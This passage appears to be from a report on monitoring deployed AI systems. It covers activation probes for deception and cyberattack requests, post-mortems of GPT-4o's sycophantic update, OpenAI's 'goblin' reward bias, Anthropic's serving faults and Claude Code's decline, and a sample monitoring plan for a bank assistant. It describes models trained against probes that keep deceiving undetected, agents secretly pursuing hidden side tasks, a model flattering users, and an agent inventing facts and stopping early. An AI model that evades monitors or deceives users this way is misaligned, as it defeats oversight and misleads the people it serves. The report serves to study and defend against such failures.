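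Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms creates a more serious problem, because the model can lower the penalty either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor misses. Kumar cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which training against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance, although the model kept producing deceptive answers. Kumar adds that researchers have tested only the probe used in training, so it is unknown whether a new probe trained on the changed model could detect the deception.

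Developers can train a model against its monitor by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which training put pressure on the written reasoning of leading models, which many monitors read. Choosing between versions of a model by how many alarms they raise has a similar but weaker effect.

The score can also mislead people who are improving the monitor. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The designs improved less on new test data than their scores suggested, partly because the search favoured lucky random starts. In a separate search for prompts that would get past a model's defences, some early candidates were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing reply as a success. Kramár and colleagues changed that rule, and they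 recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

The bank should keep a second monitor out of all decisions about training and design, as with the staff's verdicts on solved problems, so that it can tell whether fewer alarms mean fewer failures.

### How probes cope with new kinds of input

Activation probes are cheap because the model computes the activations anyway. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Before that, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short inputs and tested some of them on inputs of nearly a million tokens. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each input and judged it directly:

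| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
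| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal. In an input of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request makes up one part in 9,000 of the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the request wherever it is, but every additional harmless token adds a chance of a false alarm. The selected probe reduces this problem by averaging over short windows before taking the highest value.

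Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, with 1.3 per cent of long attacks missed, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe handled long inputs but still missed over two-fifths of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error, though with wide error bars, by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This costs far less than sending everything to the language model.

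A change of style can also make a probe fail. Kumar's probes for the largest Gemma 3 model fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as slang or pirate speech. After he added four styles to the training data, the average AUC on four other styles was 0.983, so the training data did not have to include every style in advance.

Deception of a kind the probe had not been trained on was harder to detect. When Kumar trained a probe on the instructed lies and tested it on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, its AUC for the largest model was 0.147, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than deceptive ones.

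How well a probe carries over depends on what it monitors. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds within the same concept:

| Concept | Typical AUC, generated conversations | Typical AUC, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Situations with high stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
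| Replies that could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained to recognise one way of ignoring an instruction, such as an unjustified refusal, is not much better than guessing at recognising others. More examples of the same kind would help little, because each kind needs its own examples. For all three concepts, the probes did better on generated conversations than on real ones, so a test that uses only generated conversations would overestimate how well they work.

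The evidence is divided on whether one probe can detect deception in general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with more training data and larger probes. Their data set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking examples from existing data sets and adding follow-up questions, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with true or false replies. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly working on a side task. The probes' best AUCs on two benchmarks were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best language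 models that judged the agents' actions from text. The probes improved as the researchers added training data.

However, the researchers aided these probes by adding a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On the benchmark with longer runs, they asked about a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms. An operator would not know in advance which question suits an unexpected failure.

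The bank can estimate how well its own probe would detect a new kind of failure by leaving out one known kind at a time. With five kinds, it trains the probe and sets the threshold on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until it has left out each kind once. If the probe catches 90 per cent of failures in four of these tests but 20 per cent in the other, the average is 76 per cent. The 20 per cent is the more cautious forecast for a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

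## What monitoring of live services has caught and missed

Companies seldom publish accounts of failures that their own monitoring missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of four such episodes between April 2025 and April 2026, and none mentions an automatic alarm that went off before people noticed the problem. These cases can't show how often monitoring works, because a fault that an alarm catches within minutes rarely gets a public report.

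### A ChatGPT update that agreed too much

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. After two days of monitoring usage and user feedback, the company concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

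OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

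Those ratings were not an independent check, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If users prefer to hear that they are right, both the training and the test will favour a model that tells them so. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post adds that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

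A test with paired questions could have caught this before the release. In each pair, the user describes the same quarrel, once as the tenant and once as the landlord. The test measures the share of pairs in which the model sides with whoever is asking. If that share rose from 20 to 30 per cent between model versions, about 290 pairs per model version would be enough to detect the rise with 80 per cent power.

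OpenAI has since decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let testers' judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good. The company doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to tell how many good updates this rule would delay.

### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times asked the team to add them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but how often the words appeared did not look alarming at the time.

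Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count.

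To find the cause, the company compared answers a model had written to the same tasks during training, some with the creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the data sets examined. An unbiased reward would do so in about half. The post doesn't give the number of data sets or how much higher the scores were, but the result fits the concentration of goblin mentions in one personality.

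The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to samples with it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own answers as examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many such mentions. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples, so the size of their effect is unknown.

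Live traffic alone would have been misleading in March. Mentions fell when Nerdy disappeared from the product, but the habit was already in the next model's training data.

A monitor could have found the goblins by comparing the frequency of every word between versions, without anyone choosing the word in advance. If a word appears in one reply in 10,000, a rise of 175 per cent takes its count from 100 to 275 in a million replies from each version, a difference of about nine standard errors. A threshold of five standard errors would flag that word while keeping the chance of any false alarm among 50,000 words below 5 per cent. With only 100,000 replies from each, the difference is 2.9 standard errors, and about a hundred words would rise by at least that many standard errors by chance.

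Many of the real changes in word use would be harmless, such as those caused by people asking about a new film or an election, so an analyst would have to read examples of the words that rose most. Splitting the counts by personality would help, since Nerdy's share of the mentions would immediately show the source. General measures of output variety would barely change if one rare word were used more often.

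### Faults in serving the model

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their dates and effects. The last column lists checks that could have detected each fault more directly than a test of answer quality.

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Effect | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
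| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Count ordinary requests that reach those servers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts; obvious errors in code | Share of English replies with characters from another script |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Compare tokens chosen at temperature zero with a trusted calculation |

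Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He was discussing a notice on Anthropic's status page that described 56.5 hours of lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1. The later post-mortem shows that the corrupted output lasted until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic added the older model Opus 3 to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty deployment.

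The routing error was the hardest to detect from averages. At first it affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The post-mortem doesn't give the faulty route's effect on the success rate, but if it cut the rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that would take nearly a million answers from before the change and as many from after it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests took the wrong route. On the same assumption, the overall rate would have fallen by 3.2 points, which takes about 2,600 answers from each period to detect. Testing each group of servers separately would have required only about 80 answers from each.

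The average also did not show how unevenly users were affected. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users got one bad reply after another. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic says its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss such mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day, which had increased the misrouted traffic. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Fixed test prompts would avoid the privacy problem because they contain no customer data.

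The compiler bug shows why such prompts should go through the live service. Its effects varied with the batch size and with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next. A copy of the model on an engineer's test machine might never have reproduced the bug. Tracking the model's token probabilities might have missed it too, because the fault was in the step that uses those probabilities to select a token. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

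### Claude Code and the outside audit

Of the three product changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026, the lower default for reasoning effort lasted longest, at 34 days, from 4 March to 7 April. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April, and the cap on reply length lasted four, from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic started to investigate complaints in early March but did not initially reproduce the problems in its internal use or evaluations.

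The tests had partly worked for the first change, showing slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort. Anthropic judged that users would accept this trade-off, but many did not. Comparing how often users on each setting had to correct the model's work might have corrected that judgement, but more testing of the same kind would not have.

The second change got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. One was an internal trial of message queuing, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

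The bug also had a side effect that was easier to measure than quality. The service normally stores text it has already processed in a cache, so the next request needs less computation. The bug deleted reasoning on every turn, which made requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster. A monitor could have compared cache misses in resumed sessions before and after the release, without judging any answers.

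Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline from the third change. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent fall for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Detecting a fall of three percentage points takes roughly a thousand questions, even when the same questions are used before and after the change. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

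An outside benchmark, Marginlab's daily public tracker, did no better. It still rated Claude Code's performance as nominal in early April, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026). If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day, each day's score would have a standard error of about seven points, too large to reveal a change of a few points. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions.

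The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April she filed a complaint with an analysis of her team's logs, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April, and Claude wrote the analysis. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny.

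| Claim in the audit | Support from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's work was worse in March | The post-mortem confirms a harmful change from 4 March |
| The model's reasoning had become about 67 per cent shorter by late February | The post-mortem lists no change in February; Cherny says a new default on 9 February would have affected reasoning length |
| The decline in quality followed the hiding of reasoning from users | Cherny says the hiding changed only the display, not the reasoning |
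| The amount of reasoning depends on how busy the servers are | Neither account supports this |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the audit's symptoms closely match the three causes in the post-mortem, but the dates match much less well. The audit's data end two weeks before the cap on reply length and include only the first week of the bug that deleted reasoning. The lower default effort setting may not have affected the team much either, because *The Claude Code Nerf* reports Laurenzo saying that they had been using maximum effort for some time without any improvement.

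Adaptive thinking, the default introduced on 9 February, is a better candidate. With it, the model sets how much it reasons at each turn. After reading five transcripts from another user who had chosen high effort, bcherny wrote that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was, but they suggest a cause that the post-mortem does not mention.

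The audit's most useful measure is the number of files the agent read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same time, the share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code, so the measure is plausibly linked to quality.

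The baseline is weak, however. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the first week, which has only a few days of data, and 6.3 in the second, before adaptive thinking arrived. Judging by the percentages, the baseline covers only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 after 8 March. In early March, the team also went from running a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more, across ten projects. This came too late to explain the fall in mid-February, but different work may account for some of the later decline.

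benvanik also reports that a program which looked for phrases such as "should I continue?" caught 173 attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility in 17 days, after catching none before 8 March. The team had added each phrase in response to an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was looking yet. Searching the stored transcripts from January and February for the same phrases would give a fairer comparison. To separate a change in the product from a change in the work, the team could also have repeated the same 30 coding tasks every week and tracked the number of files read per edit.

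### What practitioners say is missing

For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and gathered views on monitoring at three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. The report summarises opinions and published work but does not test monitoring methods.

They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system works as intended), operations (whether the infrastructure gives consistent service), human factors (how people interact with the system), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Claude Code's weaker work falls under functionality, the routing error under operations, and GPT-4o's flattery under human factors. A company that assigns these categories to different teams needs a way to connect their findings, because an operational fault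 may first appear as a complaint about quality.

Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list match the four cases:

- **Drift:** Participants did not know how to tell when a model had become stale. Correct answers to compare with often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist.
- **Baselines and thresholds:** They wanted agreed limits that would trigger a review, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline at all.
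- **Logging:** When parts of a system run on different machines, it is hard to combine their records. Anthropic's engineers had a related difficulty when they tried to connect complaints with recent changes.
- **Validated methods:** Participants lacked trusted standards and did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. They were also unsure what to do after finding an anomaly.

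User feedback helped to reveal the failures in these cases, but workshop participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether that should depend on the level of risk.

### A monitoring plan for one agent

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on a rented model, looks up fees and accounts, and handles 5,000 conversations a day. There are no standard thresholds, so the bank has to choose its own. The values below are starting points to adjust after a month of logs from normal service.

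| Signal | Frequency | Starting threshold | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 fixed test conversations on the old and new versions of the whole product | Before any change to the model, prompt, tools or settings | A net fall of more than 2 percentage points, or a tester's written objection | The release manager holds the change |
| 200 fixed questions sent through the live service | Daily | A CUSUM alarm, with the settings given below | The engineer on duty restores the previous version |
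| Fees quoted without a lookup in the same conversation | Daily | 4 per cent, if 2 per cent is normal | The engineer on duty reads 20 cases and decides whether to restore it |
| The same tool call with the same result | During every conversation | Five times | The software passes the customer to a member of staff |
| Replies in an unexpected script or a broken format | Hourly | Ten times the usual number, and at least three | The engineer on duty contacts the model's provider |
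| Customers who dispute an answer or ask for a person, by language | Daily | Above 99 per cent of normal days, two days in a row | The service manager reads 30 conversations |
| Random sample of 200 conversations, read by staff | Monthly | 6 percentage points below the baseline | The service manager asks for a full test |
| Frequency of every word compared with its frequency at launch | Weekly | No alarm; a list of the 20 largest rises | An analyst reads examples |

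The test conversations should include some that resume after an hour's pause, some that last 50 turns, and some in which the customer confidently states something false. About 300 more pairs of questions could test whether the assistant sides with whoever is asking. The bank should score these groups separately.

Suppose 20 of the 200 daily questions normally fail. The CUSUM could then use an allowance of 25 failures a day and an alarm threshold of 15. If failures rise to 30 a day, the alarm goes off on the fourth day. False alarms should be years apart if the questions fail independently. A short outage could still cause one, so the monitor should record failed connections separately.

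The monthly sample can detect only large changes. With a success rate of about 90 per cent and a baseline sample of the same size, a six-point change is twice the standard error. The word counts have a similar limit. In 35,000 replies a week, a 175 per cent rise would stand out for a word that normally appears in one reply in 1,000, but not for one that appears in one in 10,000.

The bank also needs a single dated list of every change it makes and the provider's announcements. When an alarm goes off, the engineer can check whether it began soon after a change. If the fixed questions still succeed, the engineer should look at what customers are asking, and at long or resumed conversations, which the short fixed questions don't cover.

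The engineer on duty must be able to restore the previous version without waiting for approval. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the bank might send fee questions to staff instead. The bank can rehearse this every three months by putting a faulty prompt into a copy of the assistant without telling the engineer on duty, then timing how long the alarm and the return to normal service take.
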